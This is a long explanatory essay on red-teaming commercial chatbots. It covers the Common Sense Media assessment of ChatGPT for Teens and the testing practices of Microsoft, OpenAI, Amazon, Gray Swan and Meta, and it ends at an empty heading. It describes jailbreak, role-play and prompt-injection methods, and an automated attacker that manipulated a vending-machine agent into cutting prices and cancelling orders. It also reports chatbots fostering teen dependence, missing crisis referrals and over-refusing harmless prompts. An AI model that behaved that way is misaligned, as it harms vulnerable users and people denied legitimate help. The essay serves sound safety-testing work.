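OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for teenagers' accounts. It is not a separate model like Character.AI's. On launch day, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a distinct version for minors in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but wanted evidence that it worked.

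Their organisation published its own evidence on 7 October and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, from accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17. They also used some accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

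The new version refused explicit sexual role-play, and clinicians judged much of its mental health advice sound. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for a minimum number of calories, ChatGPT declined to give one and urged her to tell her mother. Its failures were in age prediction, study tools, friend-like conversation, parental alerts and crisis referrals.

**Age prediction.** Testers using the 19-year-olds' accounts sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as middle-school homework and locker combinations. They also wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers but never switched the accounts to the teen version. A week may be too short for a system that uses long-term habits, but since it also considers what users talk about, it might have been expected to react to a user who says she is 13.

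Parents can set Study Hours in ChatGPT, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode. The mode works by adding "@study" to each message, and a teenager can leave it by deleting the word. Once the word was deleted, ChatGPT completed every assignment it received. OpenAI's help page describes the setting only as a way to choose how chats start, so the dispute is partly over what parents will assume.

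OpenAI's rules for under-18s tell the model not to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much she talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same words it had used before the launch.

OpenAI promises to notify a linked parent in some high-risk situations. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and had testers describe suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Two alerts arrived after the launch on another account, which testers had used for hundreds of prompts over several weeks. The organisation concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

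OpenAI rejects this. It argued in a statement to Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. It had told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The testers found that some accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer.

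The accounts that had been linked for longer are evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but Common Sense Media doesn't say how many there were. Common Sense Media's explanation is also uncertain, because an account with weeks of history has usually been linked for weeks too. Alerts about eating disorders only went live on 10 September, so any earlier test of them was bound to fail. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the organisation confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched, but Common Sense Media wrote in its own report that some arrived more than four weeks after the announcement.

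Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reported that OpenAI employees review flagged messages before the company sends an alert, which it aims to do within an hour. The review should prevent some false alarms, but even an hour is a long time if a child is in immediate danger.

OpenAI's objection about timing doesn't apply to crisis referrals, because ChatGPT's answers don't depend on whether a parent is linked. The table shows what share of the answers to the 201 serious prompts contained each kind of help.

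| Help in the answer | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six answers and could easily be chance. The fall in hotlines is harder to dismiss as chance. The share of answers that included them fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression. For drugs, the share rose from 4% to 58%, and ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that did not need them.

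Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the decline. KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, but that would not readily explain such a harsh verdict. Whatever the cause, a 13-year-old whom ChatGPT correctly placed in the protected tier in September was less likely to get a hotline number than one who asked the same questions in July.

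## Planning and running red-team tests of a commercial chatbot

Common Sense Media could test ChatGPT for Teens only from the outside and mostly through ordinary accounts. A company that red-teams its own chatbot can start before launch, test parts of the system separately and read the logs. The pharmacy chain might run one month-long round of such tests just before its chatbot launches.

### Choosing the harms

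The chain could collect known attacks and try them all, or it could start with the damage its chatbot could do and work back to how that might happen. Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, prefers the second approach. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, find that it is more likely to turn up faults that matter in practice. The same language model might help one company's customers write stories and summarise patient records for another, and a mistake in a patient's summary can do far more harm than one in a story.

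OpenAI plans its tests in a similar way when it brings in outsiders. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, suggest asking of each area what the risk is, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. The pharmacy chain's answers might look like this:

| Harm | Who sends the message | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
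| A child gets too much medicine | A parent with an honest question | A wrong dose, or a refusal with no helpline |
| A customer takes an overdose on purpose | Someone in distress | Help with the overdose, or no offer of support |
| Someone gets a controlled drug without a prescription | Someone who hides the purpose | Practical advice on getting it |
| A customer's medical details leak | Someone posing as that customer | Anything from the customer's record |
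| The chain has to honour a false promise | A prankster or a confused customer | An invented price, refund or policy |

Testing how a chatbot responds to an ordinary user, such as a parent, is as important as testing how it responds to someone seeking codeine. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it, yet most research assumes an attacker. Microsoft's testers have therefore posed as people who were grieving, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. The company has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for these tests, including examples of acceptable and risky answers and a ranking of possible harms by severity.

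A chatbot for teenagers needs different test scenarios. Vaishnavi J, whose consultancy sells such tests, has simulated requests to keep secrets from adults and grooming disguised as friendship. In her experience, teenagers judge from the tone of a refusal whether a chatbot is worth confiding in. Testers who record only whether the chatbot refused would miss this.

Testers can also skip tests for some harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues see little need to test a small model for help with weapons if it contains only rudimentary knowledge of them. A large general-purpose model may contain much more, but its provider can test for that better than the pharmacy chain can, so the chain's testers can spend most of their time on medicines.

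### Bare model or finished product

The chain then has to decide which version to test. Ahmad and colleagues compare four:

| Version | What tests can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | What the model is able to do | It is hard to use and behaves unlike the final product |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses | The filters around it may be missing |
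| Unreleased model with all its safeguards | Whether the filters work too | Measures such as account bans may be missing |
| Live product | What users really get | Users may meet the faults before the testers do |

Usually only the provider can test the first version. The pharmacy chain can test something close to the second by sending messages directly to the rented model, without its own system prompt and filters. It can test something close to the third by using its finished website before launch.

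If there is time to test only one, the finished website is the better choice. An attack that works on a bare model may fail against the product, and the product can also fail through a part that has nothing to do with AI. Testing the model alone would have missed the flaw that Microsoft's testers found in one AI service that processed video, where an outdated piece of ordinary video software could have let an attacker into internal systems.

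The bare model is still useful for comparison. Suppose the testers hold the same 500 conversations with both versions, and the bare model gives 40 bad answers while the finished product gives 4. Most of the protection then comes from the chain's own prompt and filters, so the chain should repeat the tests whenever it changes either.

How testers access the chatbot also affects what they notice. Through the API, they can use software to send thousands of messages, while on the public website they see the same buttons, notices and delays as customers. OpenAI has given testers a screen that displays several answers to one message side by side, which makes inconsistent behaviour easier to spot.

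### Who does the testing

Companies can use several kinds of tester in the same round, and large ones often do.

| Testers | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | They know the product and can start early | They may share the blind spots of the people who built it |
| Outside experts | They can judge specialised answers and are more independent | They are expensive, and the company decides what they may see |
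| Contractors | They can work through thousands of conversations by hand | They may lack expertise and have little control over the work |
| Competitors for public prizes | They bring many different ideas and a strong wish to succeed | They look for whatever the prizes reward |
| Automated testers | They can repeat tests cheaply after every change | They depend on the quality of their examples and scoring |

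At Microsoft, the red team looks for faults and the product teams fix them, so the testers don't have to defend their own work. Ahmad and colleagues recommend internal testers for products too confidential to share and for early rounds, which can show external testers where to look.

Companies choose outside experts to suit the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to areas such as natural science and cybersecurity. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misleading pictures and bias mattered more. The pharmacy chain would want a paediatric pharmacist, somebody who has worked on a poison helpline and speakers of its customers' main languages. OpenAI gives independence as one reason for using outsiders, but they are only partly independent when the company selects them and decides how much access they get. Early access can also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research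 or business.

Amazon brought in Chatterbox Labs, a testing firm now owned by the software company Red Hat, to test its Nova 2 models during training, whereas many outside testers see a model only when it is nearly finished. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, and their poster, *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, describe the arrangement. Chatterbox's software ran inside Amazon's network, so Amazon did not have to send out unfinished models. A joint team tested each version and gave the training staff general findings, such as overall scores and the kinds of attack that worked.

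Nobody at Amazon saw the test prompts, not even the Amazon members of the testing team. If the staff training the model had seen them, they might have taught it to refuse those particular prompts, and its score would then have overstated how much its behaviour had improved.

Safety did not improve steadily across the repeated tests. On one test, an intermediate version resisted attacks slightly better than a later one. The two latest versions had similar average attack success rates but were weak against different kinds of attack, so anyone who saw only the averages could have concluded that the update changed little.

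There is little public evidence that the collaboration succeeded. The paper gives no attack success rates, and in place of evidence for one of its lessons, it has a leftover drafting question about whether such evidence exists. It also claims that one of Chatterbox's methods "guaranteed" that better scores meant a more robust model in the real world. Red Hat, which sells the software, claims only "stronger evidence" of this. The poster reports that Nova's results also improved on Amazon's separate internal tests, but doesn't attribute all of the improvement to Chatterbox.

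### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs a website called the Arena where people compete to break AI models. About 15,000 security specialists use it, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. One of them, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, took part in more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch the models fail.

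In 2025, Gray Swan ran a challenge to test AI agents and raised the prize pool to $170,000 after Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined as sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how Gray Swan's Arena adds submitted attacks to the benchmarks used to test later models.

A later contest tested attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models from nine companies. The website showed each participant a different set of invented names for the models, so that people would not pick targets by reputation. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks.

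Participants succeeded in 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of submissions. The rates differ because participants could try several times before submitting. Neither rate measures how often an agent fails in ordinary use, since every participant was trying to make it fail.

For the same reason, the pharmacy chain would learn little from a contest like this about how its chatbot treats a frightened parent. Exercises that recruit more widely may do better. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a test of three language models for the US standards agency NIST, in which any adult living in the United States could enter the online qualifying round. It enrolled 457 people. Another exercise, in Singapore, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, a task for which local knowledge probably matters more than skill at breaking software.

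Companies that run competitions can have conflicts of interest. Forbes BiH reports that OpenAI was Gray Swan's first customer, and that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI committee that oversees the safety of major launches. These ties are relevant to anyone reading about Gray Swan's tests in OpenAI's system cards, though they don't show that any of its results are wrong.

### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

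In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had used hundreds of contractors to test other companies' chatbots. The contractors worked for Covalen on a project known internally as Cannes. They set up accounts with false names and ages under 18, sent messages and pictures to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and copied the answers into spreadsheets. One round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts, according to Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini*. The project was still active in April 2026.

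WIRED saw one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. Many were in the voice of a child in crisis.

Meta defended the work as "a responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make chatbots safe and suitable for young users. It also said that it doesn't train its own models on the results of such comparisons. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the prompts for WIRED. She said that a long, large project with accounts posing as children was "outside what is usually described as 'industry standard' evaluation". She was also troubled by the secrecy and thought that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive behaviour.

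Meta can reasonably defend posing as children, because the only other way to find out what a chatbot tells a 13-year-old is to use a real child. Common Sense Media's testers also posed as children, but it published its results. So did the watchdog group in O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, and the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the group's conversations with ChatGPT. Meta told neither the public nor its rivals about its tests, so parents learned nothing from the 45,000 prompts about which chatbot was safer.

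The documents that WIRED saw don't show whether or how Meta used the answers. The safety and competitive explanations can both be true, contrary to The Next Web's article, because the same spreadsheet could help Meta improve its own chatbot and identify its rivals' weaknesses.

Meta's testing also appears to have broken its rivals' rules. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, notes that OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety tests and that Character.AI forbids false personas. Google and Character.AI said they had not authorised the tests, and OpenAI said it was looking into them. Google added that Gemini's answers to the sample prompts it saw seemed to follow its policies.

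Some contractors feared that a chatbot's answer might contain sexual material about a child, which they would then have created or saved. Two lawyers who looked at examples for WIRED thought the prompts did not amount to such material, but the workers did not have that reassurance while doing the job. One of them said, "I've seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't while doing this job."

Authorised testers face similar strain. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, and warn that the work can be especially hard on members of marginalised groups. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft want testers to be able to stop when they need to. A contractor with a daily quota of messages about suicide may find it difficult to stop unless the company that ordered the work plans for it.

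### Writing and varying the conversations

For each harm on the pharmacy chain's list, its testers need to decide who the imaginary customer is, what that person wants and how the conversation develops. Some conversations should be long, since Kumma gave its worst answers late in conversations. Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses everything could pass the test.

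Attackers may disguise a request, invent a role for the chatbot or lead up to the real question gradually. Testers can imitate these tactics without advanced mathematics. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as software-optimised ones, and sometimes better. Real attackers also tend to use simple methods.

People usually write the first examples, and software can then vary the wording, language and length. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT does this, and it also holds whole conversations and scores the answers. Other tools generate prompts from a written policy. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) used his company's software to write 25 test prompts for each of ten policies and sent all 250 to 20 commercial models. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. They did very well on misinformation,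 averaging 95.7%, and very badly on privacy and impersonation, averaging 24.3%.

Testing a chatbot in another language takes more than translating the tests, because what counts as offensive or dangerous differs between cultures. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Their safety training was only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. This may not hold for languages with much less text on the internet, so a chain with many Somali-speaking customers, for example, should test in Somali.

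Testers also have to send each message several times, because a chatbot's answers vary. In a test for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft sent each prompt 50 times. If a chatbot answers a question badly one time in 20, a tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of missing the fault. Making 50 independent attempts reduces that chance to about 8%.

Some companies now run automated tests continuously. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* describes a programme launched in 2026 by ASAPP, which sells AI systems for customer service. ASAPP says its software checks these systems for more than 50 kinds of weakness and records the attack success rate for each update. One such weakness is making business or legal commitments without authority, as the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot did. Continuous testing suits a product that changes often, because earlier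 results are weak evidence about a new model. The announcement is evidence that ASAPP tests its products, but it gives no success rates, so it does not show that they are safe.

For every test, OpenAI asks its testers to record the conversation, the type of harm, its severity and how they judged it. The pharmacy chain should also note the model version, system prompt and filter settings. Without these details, its developers may be unable to reproduce a fault.

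### Scoring the answers and checking the scorers

The testers should agree on what counts as a failure before they see the answers, as Common Sense Media's psychiatrists did with crisis resources. Someone else's criteria may not fit. For example, one of Contreras's policies forbids medical advice without a disclaimer, so a correct and urgent answer to the parent's paracetamol question would fail if it left one out.

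Some findings are hard to judge even with good criteria. Ahmad and colleagues describe sorting findings by whether an existing policy covers them, and sometimes writing a new policy. For example, when testers tried the voice version of GPT-4o, it occasionally imitated the user's voice. This created a risk of fraud, and it was also not what the product was supposed to do.

People can't read every answer in a large automated test, so companies often use another language model to judge them. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. The pharmacy chain could let a model judge whether an answer is rude, while pharmacists read the answers about doses.

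Someone then has to check the judge, usually by having people label a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts and then comparing their labels with the judge's. Dupuy and colleagues updated their judge as Nova's answers changed and kept its accuracy above 95%, but accuracy alone can hide serious mistakes.

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives 30 bad answers out of 1,000. The judge catches 27 of them and wrongly fails 39 of the 970 good ones. It grades 95.8% of the answers correctly, but it reports 66 failures, more than twice the true number. A judge that passed every answer would be more accurate, at 97%, but useless. The chain therefore needs to know the judge's miss rate and false positive rate as well as its accuracy.

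Human scorers make mistakes too, and two pharmacists may disagree about a borderline answer. ASAPP says its automated graders minimise human bias. They can apply one standard more consistently than a tired person, but if the standard is wrong, they will consistently repeat the error.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the chatbot passes 1,000 tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault might not have appeared. If each conversation has probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance that *n* conversations all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

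(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For *n* = 1,000, *p* is about 0.3%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run of 1,000 passes would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer for more than about 30 tests.

The table applies the bound to the 1,000 harmful messages the pharmacy chatbot receives each day, assuming the tests resemble those messages.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful messages a day that could still succeed |
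|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Fewer than 1 |

A model that passed all 25 of Contreras's prompts on one policy could therefore still fail more than a tenth of similar ones.

The bound holds only for conversations like those in the test. A thousand English tests without a failure provide very little evidence about conversations in Somali, and little about an hour-long chat if the tests were short. The number of bad answers the bound allows also depends on the size of the group. If the 1,000 tests had been a random sample of all the pharmacy's traffic, the same 0.3% would allow up to 3,000 bad answers among a million messages a day.

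Tests are often less independent than they look. If software made the 1,000 conversations by rewording 20 originals, and all versions of each original pass or fail together, the conversations amount to only 20 tests and the upper bound rises to about 14%. In practice the bound would lie between 0.3% and 14%. Scoring errors weaken the result further. If the judge notices only half of the bad answers, the bound for 1,000 independent tests doubles to 0.6%.

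Red teaming also differs from random sampling because testers choose each message after seeing the last answer. They are searching for faults, which is right before a launch, so they probably find them at a much higher rate than ordinary customers would. A determined attacker may still find something they missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarks, which put the same questions to every model and are better for comparisons.

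They also cite theoretical work showing that, for any answer a language model has some chance of giving, a long enough prompt exists that will draw it out. Testing cannot prove that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer, but it can show how hard some skilled people tried to get one and failed, if someone recorded their effort.

### Red teaming for show

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues object in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that companies and regulators present red teaming as an answer to every AI risk without agreeing on what it is. They think such claims "verge on security theater", meaning measures that look protective but may protect nobody.

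The objection is strong because a company can truthfully call its chatbot red-teamed after one afternoon with three employees or after months with outside specialists. The company usually also picks the testers, decides what they may try and chooses which results to publish. ASAPP's head of security says customers need more than a vendor's word, but the announcement contains little other evidence.

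Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. For example, outside testers of DALL-E found a way around its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. But private testing is hard for outsiders to check. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions to guide future tests.

Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, because a published attack helps anyone who wants to copy it. Ahmad and colleagues also warn about this, but they list several things a company can disclose, including the versions it tested and when, the types of harm, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced its decisions.

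That list would answer only part of the objection, because a company could publish everything on it without revealing how often its chatbot failed. The company would also need to report the number of conversations, the number of failures of each type, how many tests were variations of others and how often the scorers were wrong, none of which would teach anyone an attack. It should also say who paid the testers and whether they were free to publish.

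If a company sees its test results before setting a threshold, it can simply decide that they are good enough. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. The pharmacy chain has no outside body to set its thresholds, but before the first test it could at least write down how many wrong doses would delay the launch.

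## Turning test findings into fixes

Suppose the pharmacy chain's month of testing ends with 300 conversations that its automatic judge marked as failures. People should read them before anyone tries to fix the chatbot, because many may be good answers that the judge marked wrongly. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), software flagged 312 apparent failures and human checkers confirmed only 19. Another judge might be much more accurate, but a developer who skips this review could train the chatbot to refuse questions it had answered well.

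### Ranking the failures

The chain can then rank the confirmed faults by the damage each would do in a day. If *n* customers a day have a conversation of the relevant kind, a share *r* of those conversations fail, and each failure does harm *s*, the expected daily damage is:

*D* = *n* × *r* × *s*

The table applies this to four faults, with invented numbers.

| Fault | Conversations a day | Share that fail | Harm of one failure | Expected daily damage |
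|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds | 200 | 2% | 50 | 200 |
| No useful answer when a child has swallowed tablets | 50 | 10% | 30 | 150 |
| Practical advice on getting codeine without a prescription | 100 | 2% | 30 | 60 |
| Promise of a refund that the chain doesn't give | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 20 |

Both faults that affect honest parents rank above the codeine conversation, though it may be the most alarming one in the red team's report. The false refund ranks last although it happens most often. The ranking is only as accurate as the guesses behind it, and *r* is easy to overestimate because testers try much harder than customers to make the chatbot fail. A company may also decide to fix certain failures first, such as a fatal dose, however rare they are.

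The severity of a finding depends on the question as well as the answer. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend scoring the two separately and counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They work for Scale AI, which sells such testing. Severity also depends on the product. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) points out that the definition of safety differs widely between products. The chain, for example, might want to give its pharmacists an exact maximum dose but have its public chatbot give that dose only with a warning.

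### Finding the layer at fault

Next, the developers can work out which layer should have stopped the failure by rerunning the conversation and changing one part at a time. If the wrong dose disappears when they add the paracetamol leaflet by hand, the software that retrieves reference text probably failed to find the leaflet. If the leaflet was already in the answering model's input, the model misread it or got the conversion from pounds wrong. An output check that compared the answer with the leaflet could have caught either mistake.

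One group of testers can find faults in several parts of a system. The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software, to some by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further.

### How fast each repair is and how far it reaches

The speeds in this table are rough, and the time for testing comes on top.

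| Repair | Speed | What it covers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes | Every conversation, if the model obeys | The new instruction may conflict with an old one |
| Change a classifier's threshold | Minutes | Every message the classifier scores | More false positives or more misses |
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | Messages similar to the new examples | It may block harmless messages that look alike |
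| Train the answering model further | Weeks or longer | Potentially many subjects and wordings | Unrelated answers may get worse |
| Remove a feature | Minutes to days | Every fault in the feature, known or not | Honest users lose it too |
| Delay the release | At once | Every fault, until the release | The faults remain until somebody repairs them |

Developers can combine a quick repair with a slower one. The pharmacy chain might stop the chatbot from calculating doses by weight that afternoon and send those parents to a pharmacist, then spend two weeks building a proper dose check. A small deployer has fewer choices because it can't retrain its provider's model, although it may be able to fine-tune a copy.

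Retraining a classifier can work very well on a known kind of attack. The security consultancy ControlPlane, citing OpenAI's documentation, describes a monitor that OpenAI developed after red-teamers attacked Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The share of attacks it detected rose from 79% to 99% on a set of 77, so it missed one instead of about 16. About 90% of its flags were correct, but that share would probably be lower in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer. If the 77 included attacks used to improve the monitor, the gain overstates how well it would catch new ones.

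### Testing the repair

Rerunning only the conversation that failed is a weak test of a fix, because a system prompt that mentioned that exact question would pass. The chain should withhold some variations of each failure from the developers who fix it, then use them to test the fix. It also needs to rerun its older tests and a large set of harmless questions.

The most informative comparison uses the same questions before and after the repair. Suppose the chain asks 1,000 harmless questions each time, and the repaired chatbot refuses 22 that it used to answer and answers 7 that it used to refuse. If the repair had made no difference, each of these 29 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 22 or more new refusals would be about 0.4%. The repair has therefore probably made the chatbot more cautious. The net increase is 15 refusals per 1,000 questions, which would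 add nearly 15,000 refusals a day across the chain's harmless traffic.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company turns many known failures into fixed tests and runs them on each new generation of models to see whether old faults have come back. In 2024, OpenAI described reusing data from human red teams in this way. But a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI found that models with better scores on one such test still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even where they did not accurately predict how often a fault would occur.

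### Microsoft's cycle for Phi-3

Microsoft released its Phi-3 family of small language models in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company prepared them with a "break-fix" cycle of five stages, which it repeated several times:

1. The developers collected safety examples, including new ones written in response to the red team's findings.
2. They trained the models on these, mixed with ordinary examples so that general quality would not fall.
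3. They ran automated safety tests and picked the most promising versions.
4. A separate Microsoft red team attacked those versions.
5. The developers used the test results and the red team's findings to decide what the next round should address.

The red team played an ordinary chatbot user who asked directly for harmful content and a user who tried well-known tricks to get around the safeguards. In both roles, the team tried single messages and longer conversations. Software sent and scored many of these messages, and the testers checked its scores by hand.

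After the cycle, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts. Microsoft takes this as evidence for the whole approach, and a reduction that large is hard to explain as chance. But the comparison is with models that had no safety training, so it doesn't show how much the later rounds added to the first, although Microsoft argues that a single round would have dealt with far fewer risks. The red team's findings had also guided the training, so the models may have done better on these prompts than they would on unfamiliar ones.

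The finished models also refused many harmless requests. Microsoft used XSTest, a public test with 200 prompts a model should refuse and 250 it should answer.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Meta's Llama 3 (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Microsoft observes that models which refuse more harmful prompts tend to refuse more harmless ones too. The three Phi-3 models only partly fit this pattern, since Phi-3-mini refused fewer harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but nearly twice as many harmless ones. Llama 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Phi-3-medium, so safety does not require refusing 12% or more of harmless prompts. Microsoft gives no refusal rates for the Phi-3 models before the cycle, so it is unclear how much of the over-caution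 the repairs caused.

The fixes also did not work in every kind of conversation. When the red team tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in August 2024, the model typically refused direct requests and resisted common tricks in all four languages tested. But a role-play that developed over several messages still led it to produce sexual and violent content in all four.

The next generation of Phi models shows why developers rerun old tests. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) compares Phi-4 with Phi-3 on the same internal tests. The rate of bad answers to attempts to get round safety training fell from 11.1% for Phi-3-medium to 7.3% for Phi-4, but the rate for prompts to continue harmful text rose from 1.0% to 3.6%. The average rate over the four harm tests fell from about 12% to 8%, so the average alone would not have revealed this increase.

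### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI has since automated much of the finding and fixing. It trained GPT-Red, a language model that attacks OpenAI's other models, against defender models that were learning at the same time. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail. Defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and also finishing the user's original task, so they can't win by refusing everything.

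MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that most of the effort went into prompt injection, including instructions hidden in websites or other text that a model reads. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3.

According to OpenAI's figures, the fixes worked. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase, which is important because Microsoft's account of Phi-3 has no equivalent result.

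The lowest failure rate OpenAI reports, 0.05%, is for GPT-Red's own direct attacks. This is the least surprising figure, since the model had trained against GPT-Red. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeed. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once. The earlier and later models presumably differed in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement.

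OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. A stronger attacker avoids this problem for the kinds of attack it knows. But OpenAI's technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), acknowledges that the attacker has had less training on conversations of several turns and on attempts to obtain prohibited content. Failures in these two areas matter most for a talking toy or a companion app, and the results on prompt injection are weak evidence that OpenAI has fixed them.

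Some weaknesses need to be fixed outside the model. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, built by Andon Labs. GPT-Red got one item's price cut to $0.50, had an expensive new item listed at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested in July. A rule in the ordinary software that rejected any price below cost would stop the cheap sales even if the same attack worked on the model again.

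### Repairs when the right answer depends on context

The right response to prompt injection is usually clear, because the model should ignore the intruder's instructions. It is much harder to decide what a chatbot should tell someone who asks how much of a sedative is too much, because a nurse, a worried daughter and a person planning an overdose could all ask the same question. *Improving Fuzzy Robustness in LLM Safety with Automated Red Teaming*, a study listed in OpenAI's *Research and releases*, evaluates whether automated red teaming can strengthen safeguards in cases like this, where acceptable use depends on context.

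Automated repair is riskier here because the judge may be wrong about which answers need it. If it marks the nurse's answer as a failure, the software may write hundreds of similar examples and train the model to refuse them all. One protection is to make the attacker look for unhelpful answers as well as dangerous ones, as Google did with Gemini. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that automated red teaming found fewer unhelpful answers in the new models while their safety results stayed strong. Automated red teaming also greatly shortened the time between finding a fault and reducing it, because the software could quickly produce new tests and training examples.

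### The Australian survey of companion apps

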